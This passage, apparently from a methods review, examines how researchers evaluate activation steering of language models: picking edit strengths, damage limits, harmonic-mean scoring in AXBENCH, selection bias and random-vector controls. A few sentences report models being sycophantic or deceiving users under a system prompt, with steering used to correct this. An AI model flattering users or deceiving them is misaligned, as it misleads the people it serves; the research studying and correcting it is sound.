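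Choosing the best strength for each target also lets chance affect the results more. For emotions and personality traits, the paper chooses the strength that scores highest on the same answers it uses for the final scores. These scores are therefore somewhat too high for every method, and probably most inflated for the methods with the noisiest scores.

The paper's own method, CCS, is designed to improve the frontier by removing unwanted content from the steering vector. It starts with the average activation for the target concept minus the mean of the averages for all concepts. It then keeps only the components in directions where the target's activations vary more than those of the other concepts. In one test, about 90% of the training examples came from a single topic, which should contaminate the vector. The combined score for concept, relevance and fluency fell by 46% without the filtering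 step and by 12% with it.

CCS scored higher than six other activation methods on all three models and all four benchmarks: emotions, personality, truthfulness and the concepts of AXBENCH. With fixed settings rather than ones tuned for each concept, it still beat all six in 10 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs. But its curve crosses that of Linear-AcT, a method that transforms activations across several layers. When fluency is close to its maximum, Linear-AcT has a stronger effect on personality and AXBENCH, although CCS reaches much stronger effects on AXBENCH at lower fluency.

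Averages can also mislead when they leave out some targets. If answers about personality must score at least 90 out of 100 for both fluency and relevance, Linear-AcT improves on the unedited models by 25%, and CCS improves on them by 17%. But on Gemma, no strength of Linear-AcT meets that standard for one of the five traits, so its average leaves that trait out. On AXBENCH, raising the required quality from 1.4 to 1.5 out of 2 removes 13 of the 45 remaining concepts, including ones that the principal-component method handled badly, so the method appears to improve from 96% to 119% above the unedited level.

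CCS also beat prompting on emotions, personality and truthfulness, but not on AXBENCH concepts, which resemble those in SteerScope. On Gemma, CCS scored 89.4 against prompting's 76.7 for emotions, and 0.84 against 1.03 on AXBENCH. Prompting's advantage in SteerScope may therefore shrink or disappear for targets such as moods and traits. But the prompt in this comparison was one short instruction with the concept's name filled in, while the strength of CCS was tuned for every emotion. A fairer test would try several wordings for each target and keep the best one that meets the same quality standard.

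## Choosing an operating point and a damage threshold

A frontier rules out the settings that nobody should choose but usually leaves several others. An evaluator needs a rule to pick one of them as the operating point, and every rule depends on a judgement about how much damage the effect is worth.

### Four rules applied to one sweep

Evaluators mostly use one of four rules:

- Take the strength with the best combined score for effect and quality.
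- Take the most effective strength whose damage stays within a limit.
- Take the lowest strength that reaches a target effect.
- Take the last strength before the output collapses.

Suppose a sweep of four strengths gives these average scores, each out of 2:

| Strength | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.40 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
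| 3 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

Maximizing the arithmetic mean of the three scores gives strength 1, where the concept is barely present. Maximizing the harmonic mean, which is 3 divided by the sum of 1/score, gives strength 2. An evaluator who wants as much of the concept as possible with a fluency of at least 0.8 would choose strength 3, and one who looks only at the concept would choose strength 4.

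The choice of strength also depends on where the limit is set. A fluency floor of 1.6 leads to strength 1, a floor of 1.0 to strength 2, and a floor of 0.3 to strength 4. A target concept score of 0.8 requires strength 2, and a target of 1.0 requires strength 3. If collapse is defined as fluency below 0.5, the last strength before collapse is 3.

A damage limit suits an edit whose effect is always worth increasing, because the evaluator uses the strongest edit that stays within the limit. A target effect suits an edit that only has to be strong enough for its purpose, such as removing insults from a chatbot's answers, but it doesn't restrict damage unless the evaluator adds a limit. Stopping just before collapse is the simplest rule, but it ignores all damage before that point and leaves no margin for prompts that collapse at lower strengths than the ones in the sweep.

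The harmonic mean needs no explicit threshold, but its formula fixes how much a gain in one score counts relative to a gain in another. A small gain in a score x raises the mean in proportion to 1/x², so the lowest score counts most. At strength 2, a small gain in the concept score raises the mean (1.6/0.9)² ≈ 3.2 times as much as the same gain in the instruction score. At strength 4, a small gain in fluency raises it about 14 times as much as the same gain in the concept score. A particular user may value the scores quite differently.

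The number of quality scores also matters, since two of the three scores here measure quality. If the evaluator first averaged the instruction and fluency scores, then took the harmonic mean of that average and the concept score, strengths 2 and 3 would nearly tie, at 1.14 and 1.13.

### The harmonic mean in AXBENCH

Louapre and others took the harmonic-mean rule from AXBENCH, in which Wu and colleagues tested methods at two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models. For each layer, they used 500 concepts taken from the labels of autoencoder features, such as "layout attributes in a UI design context". For each concept, they generated answers to ten everyday instructions at each of 14 strengths, or 70,000 answers per method and layer.

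GPT-4o-mini gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for the concept, the instruction and fluency, with a separate prompt for each. When Wu and colleagues tried a single prompt for everything, a missing concept usually didn't lower the score as long as the answer followed the instruction. They included fluency because a model could otherwise score well with fragments of related words. The instruction score measures only whether the answer is on topic, so a wrong answer can still get full marks.

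For every method and concept, they chose the strength with the best combined score on five instructions and reported its score on the other five. The table gives the main results, scored out of 2. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to its activations.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
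| Prompt | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| LoReFT | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Difference of means | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Prompting did best on average. ReFT-r1 came close on the smaller model but fell far behind on the larger one. The simpler edits scored very low. By the same reasoning as for the Eiffel Tower answers, at least 76% of the answers steered with a difference of means failed completely on one of the three criteria, even at the strength chosen for each concept.

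Wu and colleagues steered the larger model with ReFT-r1 towards "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" and asked it to explain natural selection. At a factor of 0.2, the answer lacked the concept. At 1.0, the model wrote about evolution in a meadow of colourful birds. At 1.2, it wrote fluently about picnics and laughter but no longer mentioned evolution. If a judge gave that answer 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, the arithmetic mean would be 1.33 but the harmonic mean would be zero.

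AXBENCH computes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages the results, which can lead to a different choice of strength than in the worked sweep. Suppose that at strength 2, five of ten answers omit the concept and score (0, 2, 2). Of the other five, one scores (2, 2, 1), three score (2, 1, 1) and one scores (1, 1, 1). The average scores are still 0.9, 1.6 and 1.5, but the average of the ten harmonic means is 0.61.

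At strength 3, suppose one answer scores (1, 1, 0), six score (1, 1, 1), two score (2, 1, 1) and one scores (2, 2, 1). These answers also match the averages in the sweep. Their harmonic means average 0.99, so AXBENCH's rule would pick strength 3. The rule scores strengths that work moderately well on most prompts higher than strengths that work well on half of them and fail on the rest.

### Did AXBENCH choose the wrong strengths for sparse autoencoders?

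Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AXBENCH underestimated sparse autoencoders. They label features using Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag each post by topic. For each tag, they look for a feature that is active on much of the text in posts with that tag and on little of the text in other posts. They drop rare tags and features that seem to have little influence on the output, and keep the 50 best matches. They clamp these features in Gemma-2-9B at 20 strengths from 100 to 575. On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AXBENCH, but below prompting.

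Jørgensen and Hansen also used more data to choose the strength. For each feature, they used 20 instructions, repeatedly picking the strength on 15 answers and scoring it on the other five. They write that AXBENCH used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for every concept, so the two evaluations differ less on this point than the rebuttal suggests.

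A control experiment indicates that the gain came from the features and their labels. Jørgensen and Hansen evaluated 100 random features with their original labels in the new setup, apparently with the same search over strengths. A better choice of strength should have raised the scores, but they stayed close to those in AXBENCH. The choice of feature matters as well as the wording of the label, since the features that the new method selected steered better than random ones even when both kept their original labels.

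The comparison with LoRA is weaker evidence. LoRA's scores came from AXBENCH's concepts, many of them awkward or vague, while the new labels were simple topics such as dinosaurs or alcohol. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels, and LoRA might have too. The method also steered Llama-3.1-8B poorly. The rebuttal is good evidence that poor labels lowered the autoencoders' scores, as Wu and colleagues had themselves suspected, but little evidence that the strengths used in AXBENCH were bad.

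The sample answers also show a weakness in the combined score, since one judging error can reduce it to 0. When asked to clarify the sentence "The chicken is ready to eat", the model edited with a feature for cavalry added a line about a hungry horse. The judge gave the answer a concept score of 0, which made the combined score 0. A concept score of 1 would have made the combined score 1.

An answer that few users would want can also score highly. When steered with an alcohol feature, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French, then warned against excessive drinking. This answer scored 1.5 out of 2.

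### Damage limits in use

A damage limit avoids implicitly weighting damage against the edit's effect, but the evaluator has to choose a number and justify it. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, steered two models towards 36 writing styles, such as rhyme or sarcasm. They required an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100, as rated by GPT-4.1-mini. They write that earlier work generally used 50, and that they wanted a stricter limit to make repetition and incoherence unlikely. This is a reason to go above 50, but it doesn't favour 75 over 70 or 80. To support a particular number, an evaluator could ask people to read answers that score just above and just below it.

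The search first tests whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, with five questions per combination, and keeps the combination with the strongest style among those that meet the coherence limit. It then tests strengths within 0.5 of that one, in steps of 0.1. It stops early if a setting scores at least 90 for style and meets the coherence limit, on the assumption that more style would add little. A full search takes only about 100 answers per style.

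Such a small test gives weak protection against incoherent answers. Four answers with a coherence of 94 and one with 0 average 75.2, so a setting that makes one answer in five incoherent can pass. Even at the tuned settings, some styles were weak or came with incoherent text. Many styles also became weaker when Subbiah and colleagues used the same vectors for summaries and emails.

A limit can also be relative to a baseline. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* requires at least 90% of the coherence that the unedited model achieves with a well-meaning system prompt. The limit is then 85.5 for a baseline of 95 and 72 for a baseline of 80. A fixed limit of 75 would allow a loss of 20 points in the first case and 5 in the second. The relative limit isolates the damage the edit adds and depends less on how leniently the judge scores.

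Neither kind of limit prevents damage that the judge does not rate. In that paper's tests, the researchers told Llama-3.3-70B in a system prompt to deceive users, and restored much of its honesty with three steering methods. They had chosen all three settings under the same coherence limit, and coherence was about 87 to 89. But adding a fixed vector to every token damaged general abilities more than the two methods that edit only some tokens, and it caused more repetition in long conversations.

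Zai and colleagues required at least 80% of questionnaires to be completed, mainly to protect the measurement of the effect. If 20% of the questionnaires are missing and would have scored 40 points lower than the others, the reported average is 8 points too high. The largest increase they found for any personality tendency was 10.8 points, so this bias could account for most of it. Requiring 95% completion would reduce the bias to 2 points. An evaluator can justify a completion threshold by calculating how much the missing answers could change the result.

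Some evaluators weigh the damage case by case. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) rejects the most effective strength in some settings because that strength did worse in checks for side effects. This can be sensible, but other researchers can repeat the choice only if they know how large a loss the evaluators would accept.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first capping the strength below the point where the text clearly degenerates, then picking the strength that gives the most concept presence within a limit on quality loss, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy. The cap is useful because some damage measures are misleading once the text collapses. For example, repetitive text can have an excellent perplexity.

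We still have to choose a number for the budget, and an average can hide very different kinds of damage. The 5% limit on perplexity that Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used corresponds to a rise in cross-entropy of about 0.05 nats per token. That rise could come from every correct token becoming 5% less likely, which a reader would hardly notice, or from one token in a hundred, perhaps the name of a drug, becoming about 150 times less likely.

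### FaithSteer-BENCH and its three tests

Choosing a strength and judging it can be separate steps. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) choose one strength per method on calibration data, then keep it fixed for three pass-or-fail tests. A company would do the same if it set the strength once before releasing a product.

One method chooses the edit strength by efficacy alone. For each strength, it computes the average probability of the target answer on each of several multiple-choice datasets, then takes a fixed quantile of these averages to limit the influence of a single easy dataset. It selects the strength with the highest quantile value. When neighbouring strengths are almost tied, it selects one in a stable region rather than an isolated peak.

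The tests cover three questions:

- whether the edit controls the target behaviour on ordinary prompts, judged by the level, the gain over the unedited model and the consistency across prompts
- whether the model keeps its accuracy on general benchmarks
- whether the effect survives changes to the prompt, such as added role-play or Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters, digits and symbols.

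In one comparison, Ding and colleagues steered four models towards refusal with two methods, a difference of means and ITI, which takes its directions from probes. None of the eight combinations passed the test of control. General accuracy stayed within the limit on all four models with the difference of means, but on none with ITI. They chose the strength without considering damage, so a weaker ITI edit might have stayed within the limit. They acknowledge that a single operating point cannot show the whole trade-off.

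The pass marks were set on separate development data before the tests were run. This stops anyone from adjusting a pass mark to suit the results, but development data cannot determine how much loss a user should accept.

The robustness test uses the worst case, which is much stricter than the average. With ITI on Llama-2-13B, altered prompts kept 98% of the target answer's probability on average, but the worst kind of alteration kept only 65%, so the method failed. Only the difference of means on Gemma-7B passed, with a worst case of 83%.

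That pass is weaker evidence than it looks. On Gemma-7B, the probability of the target answer was 0.58 on ordinary prompts and 0.48 in Base64. On Llama-2-7B, the same method scored higher in both conditions, 0.77 and 0.51, but kept only 66% of its original probability. Gemma kept a larger share because it started lower. These small models may also be unable to read Base64, in which case the test measures their ability to decode the prompt more than the effect of steering. Comparing the edited and unedited models on the same altered prompts would help with both problems.

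### Can one threshold serve every use?

If all researchers used the same damage limit, their results would be easier to compare, and nobody could pick the limit that flatters their own method. But the claim that one limit also marks the boundary of acceptable damage depends on three premises:

1. Evaluators can measure all damage on one scale.
2. The average damage is what matters.
3. The same loss costs the same in every use.

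Two useful test cases for them are a classifier that detects diseases in chest X-rays and a creative-writing tool with style sliders, like Mallavarapu and Gu's DimSteer.

**Damage on one scale.** A coherence limit of 75 can't be applied to the X-ray classifier, because the classifier writes no text. An edit damages the classifier by causing missed diseases and false alarms on findings it should not have affected. The writing tool's text can become less fluent, contradict the plot or fail to follow the writer's request. An evaluator can combine such losses into one number, as SteerScope does with its eleven measures, but has to choose the weights. The result of SteerScope's main comparison between methods held under nearly all weights. Whether an edit passes a damage limit depends more on the weights, because an edit can be just inside the limit under one set and just outside it under another.

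Suppose 20 of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, and an edit removes 15 of the classifier's false alarms but makes it miss 6 more of the collapsed lungs. Average accuracy rises by 0.9 percentage points, while the share of collapsed lungs detected falls by 30 points. No hospital should accept this edit based on the average alone. The average is a better guide for the writing tool, because the writer sees every draft and can discard a bad one. If the tool rewrote text without showing it to anyone, nobody could catch the bad drafts.

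The acceptable failure rate depends on how the edit is used. If an edit brings an average benefit b per use and each failure does harm c, it is worth using only while the failure rate is below b/c. Suppose the writing tool improves 40% of drafts, each improvement is worth one unit, and a spoiled draft loses half a unit because the writer has to move the slider back and try again. The edit is then worthwhile up to a failure rate of 0.4/0.5 = 80%. Now suppose the edit to the classifier corrects 4% of diagnoses, and each newly missed disease does 50 times as much harm as a correction does good. The limit is then 0.04/50 = 0.08%, a thousand times lower. These figures are invented, but realistic ones would also give very different limits.

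The break-even formula also assumes that a benefit to one patient can make up for harm to another. Someone who rejects that assumption needs a separate limit on harm that applies however large the benefit is.

None of the three premises holds in general, so a shared threshold cannot determine how much damage a hospital or a writer should accept. It can still be a useful convention for comparing methods, preferably at more than one value. In Raj's experiments, a loss budget of 1 percentage point allowed an edit in fewer than half of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, while a budget of 5 points allowed one in all of them. Either result alone would give a misleading idea of how steerable the models are.

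### Limits on the worst case

When a single failure would be serious, the evaluator can apply the damage threshold to the worst-affected disease, prompt type or benchmark. In the X-ray example, the edit would fail a rule that no disease may lose more than 3 points of detection.

Worst-case limits become harder to meet as the list of cases grows, even if the edit does no harm. Suppose an edit doesn't change a model's performance on any of 20 diseases, and the evaluator measures the change for each with a standard error of 2 points. On average, the worst of the 20 will appear to lose about 3.7 points by chance, so a 3-point limit would usually reject this harmless edit. Testing more X-rays per disease reduces the problem. The evaluator can also limit the share of bad outcomes instead, as OpenAI's researchers did when they allowed at most 10% incoherent answers.

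Strict limits on rare failures also require large tests. If n independent cases produce no failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. To support the example's 0.08% limit, the evaluator would need about 3,750 X-rays with no newly missed disease.

### Margins set in advance

Medical researchers use non-inferiority trials as a standard way to show that one treatment is not much worse than another. Before the trial, they set a margin for how much worse the new treatment may be. They justify the margin by what patients would accept in return for the treatment's other advantages, such as fewer side effects or a lower price. The new treatment passes only if the confidence interval for the difference rules out a loss larger than the margin.

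Raj's rule is similar. With a budget of 3 points, a strength is eligible only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy is at least −3 points on each of three benchmarks (MMLU, a set of science questions and a test of common sense). If no strength qualifies, Raj keeps the unedited model. With a 1-point budget, this happened in 32 of the 56 combinations.

This procedure requires evidence that the edit is safe. If evaluators instead accept any edit with "no significant loss", a harmful edit is more likely to pass when the test is small. In Raj's results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points at the settings chosen under the 3-point budget. But each test had only 64 questions, and the confidence interval included zero in 42 of the 56 conditions, so an evaluator who looked only for significant losses would have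 accepted the edit in all 42.

GSM8K was not one of the three protected benchmarks, so these losses did not violate the budget. A margin covers only the abilities the evaluator lists, so the evaluator needs to justify the choice of abilities as carefully as the size of the margin.

The margin also determines how many questions the test needs. For the earlier example of a harmless edit that changes the outcome on 5% of questions, an 80% chance of passing on one benchmark requires about 440 questions with a 3-point margin and about 3,900 with a 1-point margin. Raj used between 1,172 and 1,500 questions per benchmark in the retest, which is enough for the 3-point margin but not for the 1-point margin.

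For the X-ray classifier, doctors could set a separate margin for each disease, based on how much a missed case would harm the patient. The makers of a writing tool can leave more of the decision to the user. They need to cap the slider where drafts stop being usable, but below that limit each writer can see the effect and the damage and choose a strength for each text.

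## Checking the chosen strength and reporting the whole curve

The best score in a sweep usually overstates the edit's real performance, because the evaluator picked it for being the highest. The chosen strength can also fail on inputs that the sweep left out. Evaluators therefore need to test it again on new inputs, and to publish enough of the sweep for others to check the choice or make a different one.

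### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose an evaluator tests 14 strengths on five prompts each, and all 14 are equally good. At every strength, 20% of answers succeed and score 1.2 out of 2, and the rest score 0, so the true average is 0.24. With only five prompts, some strengths will succeed three times by luck and others not at all. If F(k) is the probability that one strength succeeds at most k times, the expected number of successes at the best-looking strength is

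Σ (1 − F(k)¹⁴), summed over k from 0 to 4

The values of F are 0.328, 0.737, 0.942, 0.993 and 0.9997, so the winner averages about 2.65 successes out of five. Its score therefore averages 0.64, although no strength has a true score above 0.24.

With more prompts, the errors roughly follow a normal distribution. For 14 equally good strengths, as in the earlier frontier example, the expected excess is then 1.70 standard errors. It is 1.16 for five strengths and 0.56 for two. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so 500 prompts per strength would cut the excess in this example from 0.40 to about 0.04.

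The excess is usually smaller in real sweeps. Evaluators mostly use the same prompts at every strength, so an easy set of prompts raises all the scores together and doesn't affect the choice. If half of the error variance is common to all 14 strengths, the excess falls from 1.70 to 1.20 standard errors. Strengths that are clearly worse also have little chance of being chosen, so the excess is largest on a flat plateau, where many strengths are about equally good.

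A strength that does too much damage can also pass a damage limit by chance. Suppose the limit is a 3-point drop in accuracy, five strengths each truly lower accuracy by 3.5 points, and the standard error is 1 point. Each strength has a 31% chance of appearing to pass, and there is an 84% chance that at least one of the five will. Raj's rule, which requires the whole confidence interval to stay within the limit, reduces that 84% to about 3%.

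### Selecting on some prompts and testing on others

The usual remedy is to choose the strength on one set of prompts and score it on another. In the example, the expected score on five new prompts is 0.24, whichever strength wins. AXBENCH does this by splitting the ten instructions for each concept.

Testing on new prompts gives an unbiased score for the chosen strength, but it doesn't improve the choice. Suppose the example had one strength that succeeds on 40% of prompts and 13 that succeed on 20%. With five prompts at each strength and random tie-breaking, the evaluator would find the best strength only 29% of the time. The success rate on new prompts would then average 26%, compared with the 40% that the method could reach. Even with only two strengths to compare, the evaluator would need about 80 prompts at each for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance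 level. In practice the loss is often smaller, because a strength next to the best one tends to be nearly as good.

Five instructions per concept are enough for AXBENCH's main purpose of comparing methods. Each method's average covers 2,500 test answers, so its standard error would be below 0.02 if the scores varied as much as in the example. Difference of means scores 0.24 and sparse autoencoders score 0.16, a much larger gap. But five instructions are too few to establish the best strength for one concept or to show that the concept resists steering. Wu and colleagues plot the distribution of chosen strengths for each method, and part of that spread must be noise. Noisy selection also lowers the scores of activation edits but not of prompting, which has no strength to choose.

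An evaluator with ten instructions could choose the strength on the first five and test it on the other five, then swap the two halves and average the results, so that all ten are used for testing.

SteerScope chooses one strength per method, using all 500 concepts and ten instructions for each concept. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the strength on the full evaluation set may make the scores somewhat optimistic. The bias should be tiny, since each strength's average comes from 5,000 answers. With the scatter in the example, it would raise the score by about 0.01 on average, on the scale from 0 to 2. Using the same strength for every concept probably lowers the scores by more than this bias raises them.

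In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tune the strength on more data. They steer Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B away from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks. They use 300 philosophical questions and present each with its two answer options in both orders, because Gemma chose option A 93% of the time. They choose the strength on half the questions and test it on the other half. They repeat the choice with five random seeds, keep the strength chosen most often and hold it fixed for three test runs.

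They also disclose that 18 to 22 of the 150 test questions in each run had been used for tuning under another seed, because the halves differ between seeds. They have not measured how much this leak affects the results, but the other 85% to 88% of each test set was new.

Their rule for choosing the strength ignored damage, which led to one bad choice. For a pacifist persona vector on Qwen, it selected a strength of 500, at which the model kept repeating "the truth that is the truth". Separate test data cannot prevent this, because the model will also collapse on new prompts at that strength.

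### The same strength on other inputs

Testing on new prompts of the same kind helps show whether the chosen strength scored well only by chance, but not whether it suits other kinds of input. Yang and colleagues kept each method's strength fixed and gave the models the same instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, with 50 concepts and 20 instructions per concept. They measured every change against the unedited model in the same language. The table compares English with the average of the other four languages, on scales from 0 to 2.

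| Model and method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss |
|--|--|--|--|
| 2B, difference of means | 0.314 → 0.309 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |
| 2B, HyperSteer | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.45 |
| 2B, A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| 2B, prompt written for the concept | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| 9B, difference of means | 0.46 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.67 | 0.14 → 0.20 |

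With the difference of means on the smaller model, the concept came through as strongly in the other languages as in English, but the loss of fluency more than doubled. An evaluator who accepted a fluency loss of up to 0.3 would have approved this strength in English, but it would have exceeded that limit in the other languages. Someone who checked only efficacy would have missed this. On the larger model, the extra loss of fluency was much smaller, but relevance still fell.

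The pattern was common in the main results for the smaller model, where relevance loss grew for 11 of 13 methods and fluency loss grew for 9. The 13 methods include two prompting methods and the fine-tuned models, so not all of the problem comes from editing activations.

Yang and colleagues do not establish a cause. A vector computed from English answers may also push the model towards English words, which would disrupt a Korean sentence more than an English one. The judge model adds uncertainty. In AXBENCH's validation, five people each rated 30 answers, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.58, about as well as with each other's. These correlations don't show how well the judge rates fluency in Korean. The averages over four languages could also hide a large loss in one of them.

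Changing the type of question can do even more damage than changing the language. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that had to decide whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model always answered that it follows, even for contradictory pairs such as "Alice is married to Alice" and "Alice is married to Bob". A steering vector in a late layer, at a strength chosen with a sweep, corrected the answer for every contradiction.

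Yuan and Vlachos deliberately applied the vector only to the question types it was meant to correct, which is why the correction seemed to have no side effects. When they applied it to questions that the model already answered well, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. The vector had mostly made the model more likely to answer "contradiction". A trivia test would not detect this failure, because its answers never include that label. The damage test therefore needs some inputs that the unedited model handles correctly and that have the same possible answers as the targeted questions.

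### Random directions, reversed signs and simple baselines

A good score on new inputs does not prove that the concept's direction produced the effect, because a large edit in any direction might do the same. For example, a model disturbed so much that it answers at random would agree with users less often and so appear less sycophantic.

Kelkar and colleagues tested this with ten random vectors of the same length as the steering vector, applied at the same strength. They measured sycophancy as the logit difference between the answer that agrees with the user and the other answer. On Gemma, the random vectors lowered it by 0.15 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Vectors for three critical personas (a sceptic, a judge and a devil's advocate) lowered it by 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations more than that average. On Qwen, the random vectors lowered it by 0.76 on average, with a standard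 deviation of 0.91, and the persona vectors lowered it by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations more.

On these figures, a third to nearly half of the personas' effect on Qwen could come from disturbing the model in any direction. If the effects of random vectors follow a normal distribution, about one random vector in six would do at least as well as the weakest persona. The results on Gemma are much better evidence that the direction matters. Without the random vectors for comparison, the personas would have seemed to work better on Qwen, because its sycophancy fell further.

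SteerScope uses a stricter random vector. Yang and colleagues shuffle the labels of the training examples and then compute the difference of means. The resulting vector is unrelated to the concept but should lie among directions in which real activations vary, while an ordinary random vector points mostly in directions that the model hardly uses. Either control has to push the activations as far as the real edit does. If each method scales its push by the largest activation along its own direction, as AXBENCH does, the same factor can produce a smaller push for the control.

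Another quick check is to reverse the sign, as Yang and colleagues did for MMLU. If +α and −α both lower sycophancy, the cause is probably general disruption. Testing both signs can also show that an evaluator guessed the wrong one. Kelkar and colleagues reduced sycophancy in both Gemma and Qwen using vectors for a scientist and a contrarian, but they had to push Gemma towards these personas and Qwen away from them.

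Comparing the edit with simple baselines shows whether it was necessary. For language models, the obvious baseline is prompting. An even simpler one, for tasks with fixed labels, is adding a constant to the logit of the desired label. Yuan and Vlachos found that their steering vector behaved the same way as adding this constant on three other reasoning tests, which strongly supports their view that the vector had not repaired the model's reasoning.

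### The case for publishing the whole curve

Even a carefully tested choice of strength reflects one evaluator's judgement about how much damage is acceptable. With the full curves, readers can choose a weaker edit if they tolerate less damage, see how close the chosen strength is to collapse, and compare methods at equal damage.

*Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) includes such curves for diffusion language models, which start from masked or corrupted text and revise every position together over many steps instead of writing one token at a time. An edit's strength can therefore vary from step to step. In MDLM, a model with 124 million parameters, topic features completed half of their growth in the first 2% of the steps, while sentiment features took 23% of the steps to reach that point. Zhou and colleagues compared a uniform edit with an adaptive one that is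 strongest at the steps where the relevant features grow most.

They tested every whole-number strength from 1 to 20 on four models, with 200 texts per strength. For MDLM, they plot a classifier's confidence that the text has the desired attribute against strength, with perplexity in a separate panel. The appendix has the full curves for all methods and models. On MDLM, the uniform and adaptive edits plateau at the same confidence, but the adaptive edit reaches it with lower perplexity. At the settings chosen for single attributes, the uniform edit had 89.5% confidence and a perplexity of 86, while the adaptive edit had 89.1% confidence and a perplexity of 60.

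Measuring damage in more than one way mattered most on LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model. When Zhou and colleagues limited the uniform edit to a range of steps, the judge's fluency rating fell from 3.56 without the edit to 2.64 out of 5. Average perplexity also fell, from 7.1 to 5.1, which would normally indicate more fluent text. Strong edits had made the text repetitive, which lowers perplexity. Because the two measures disagreed on this model, Zhou and colleagues used the judge's ratings for its quality limit.

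Their summary comparisons also show why readers need the curves, because any one of them alone would mislead. At equal strength, the adaptive edit had equal or better quality than the uniform one in 97.5% of cases. This is weak evidence for the adaptive edit, because it multiplies the strength by a weight of at most 1 at each step and so delivers a smaller total dose. Comparing at equal confidence is fairer, and there the adaptive edit had better quality in 82.2% of cases. At equal quality, it had higher confidence in only 46.7% of cases. A plateau in confidence can produce these mixed results, since two edits with nearly the same confidence may differ greatly in quality.

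*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a study of social bias, gives another reason to keep the measures separate. It found that steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models, a difference that aggregate scores hid.

### Objections to publishing the curve

One objection to reporting the whole curve is that measuring damage at every strength can take a long time, even though an evaluator who chooses a strength with a sweep already has the efficacy curve. Yang and colleagues limited the time by running quick benchmarks on all 500 concepts and slow ones, such as mathematics, on a fixed subset of 50.

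Simple measurements of the vector can't replace the sweep. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship across 50 behaviours between how well steering worked and the distance between activations with and without the behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that steering Llama 2 7B was more reliable when the differences within training pairs pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of activations were well separated relative to their spread. These two measurements can help an evaluator decide which behaviours are worth a sweep, but they don't show which strength to use.

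Another objection is that readers want one number. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, offer a good compromise by reporting how strongly a trait appears when average coherence is exactly 80, and again when coherence equals that of prompting. For each target, they search for two strengths that give coherence just above and just below it, then interpolate. This compares methods at the same coherence and takes far fewer runs than a full grid. But the search assumes that coherence crosses the target only once, and a ranking of methods at 80 may not hold at 90. The number works well as a summary next to the full curve.

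A third objection is that the curves for different methods measure strength in incompatible units. Plotting efficacy against damage makes the methods comparable, but the plot no longer shows which strength to use. The evaluator can report both in one table that lists the strength, efficacy and every damage measure for each setting.

### How presentation changes the result

A published curve can still mislead if it leaves out some settings. The main figure for SteerScope ends each curve at its highest concept score, so it doesn't show how fast the output deteriorates beyond the peak. Most of the omitted settings are poor choices because the concept score has stopped rising, but the rate of deterioration matters to anyone whose inputs respond more strongly than the test prompts. Yang and colleagues give the complete sweeps in the appendix.

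The same figure leaves out methods whose concept gain never reaches 0.2. The main table of the cross-lingual test also omits weak methods, because it reports the share of the English effect that remains in other languages, and that ratio is meaningless when the English effect is near zero. This justifies omitting the ratio but not the other measurements. In the appendix, relevance loss and fluency loss both grew for all ten omitted methods on the smaller model. With these included, relevance loss grew for 21 of 23 methods and fluency loss for 19 of 23, a stronger pattern than in the main table. For the linear probe, one of the omitted methods, fluency loss rose from 0.12 to 0.39.

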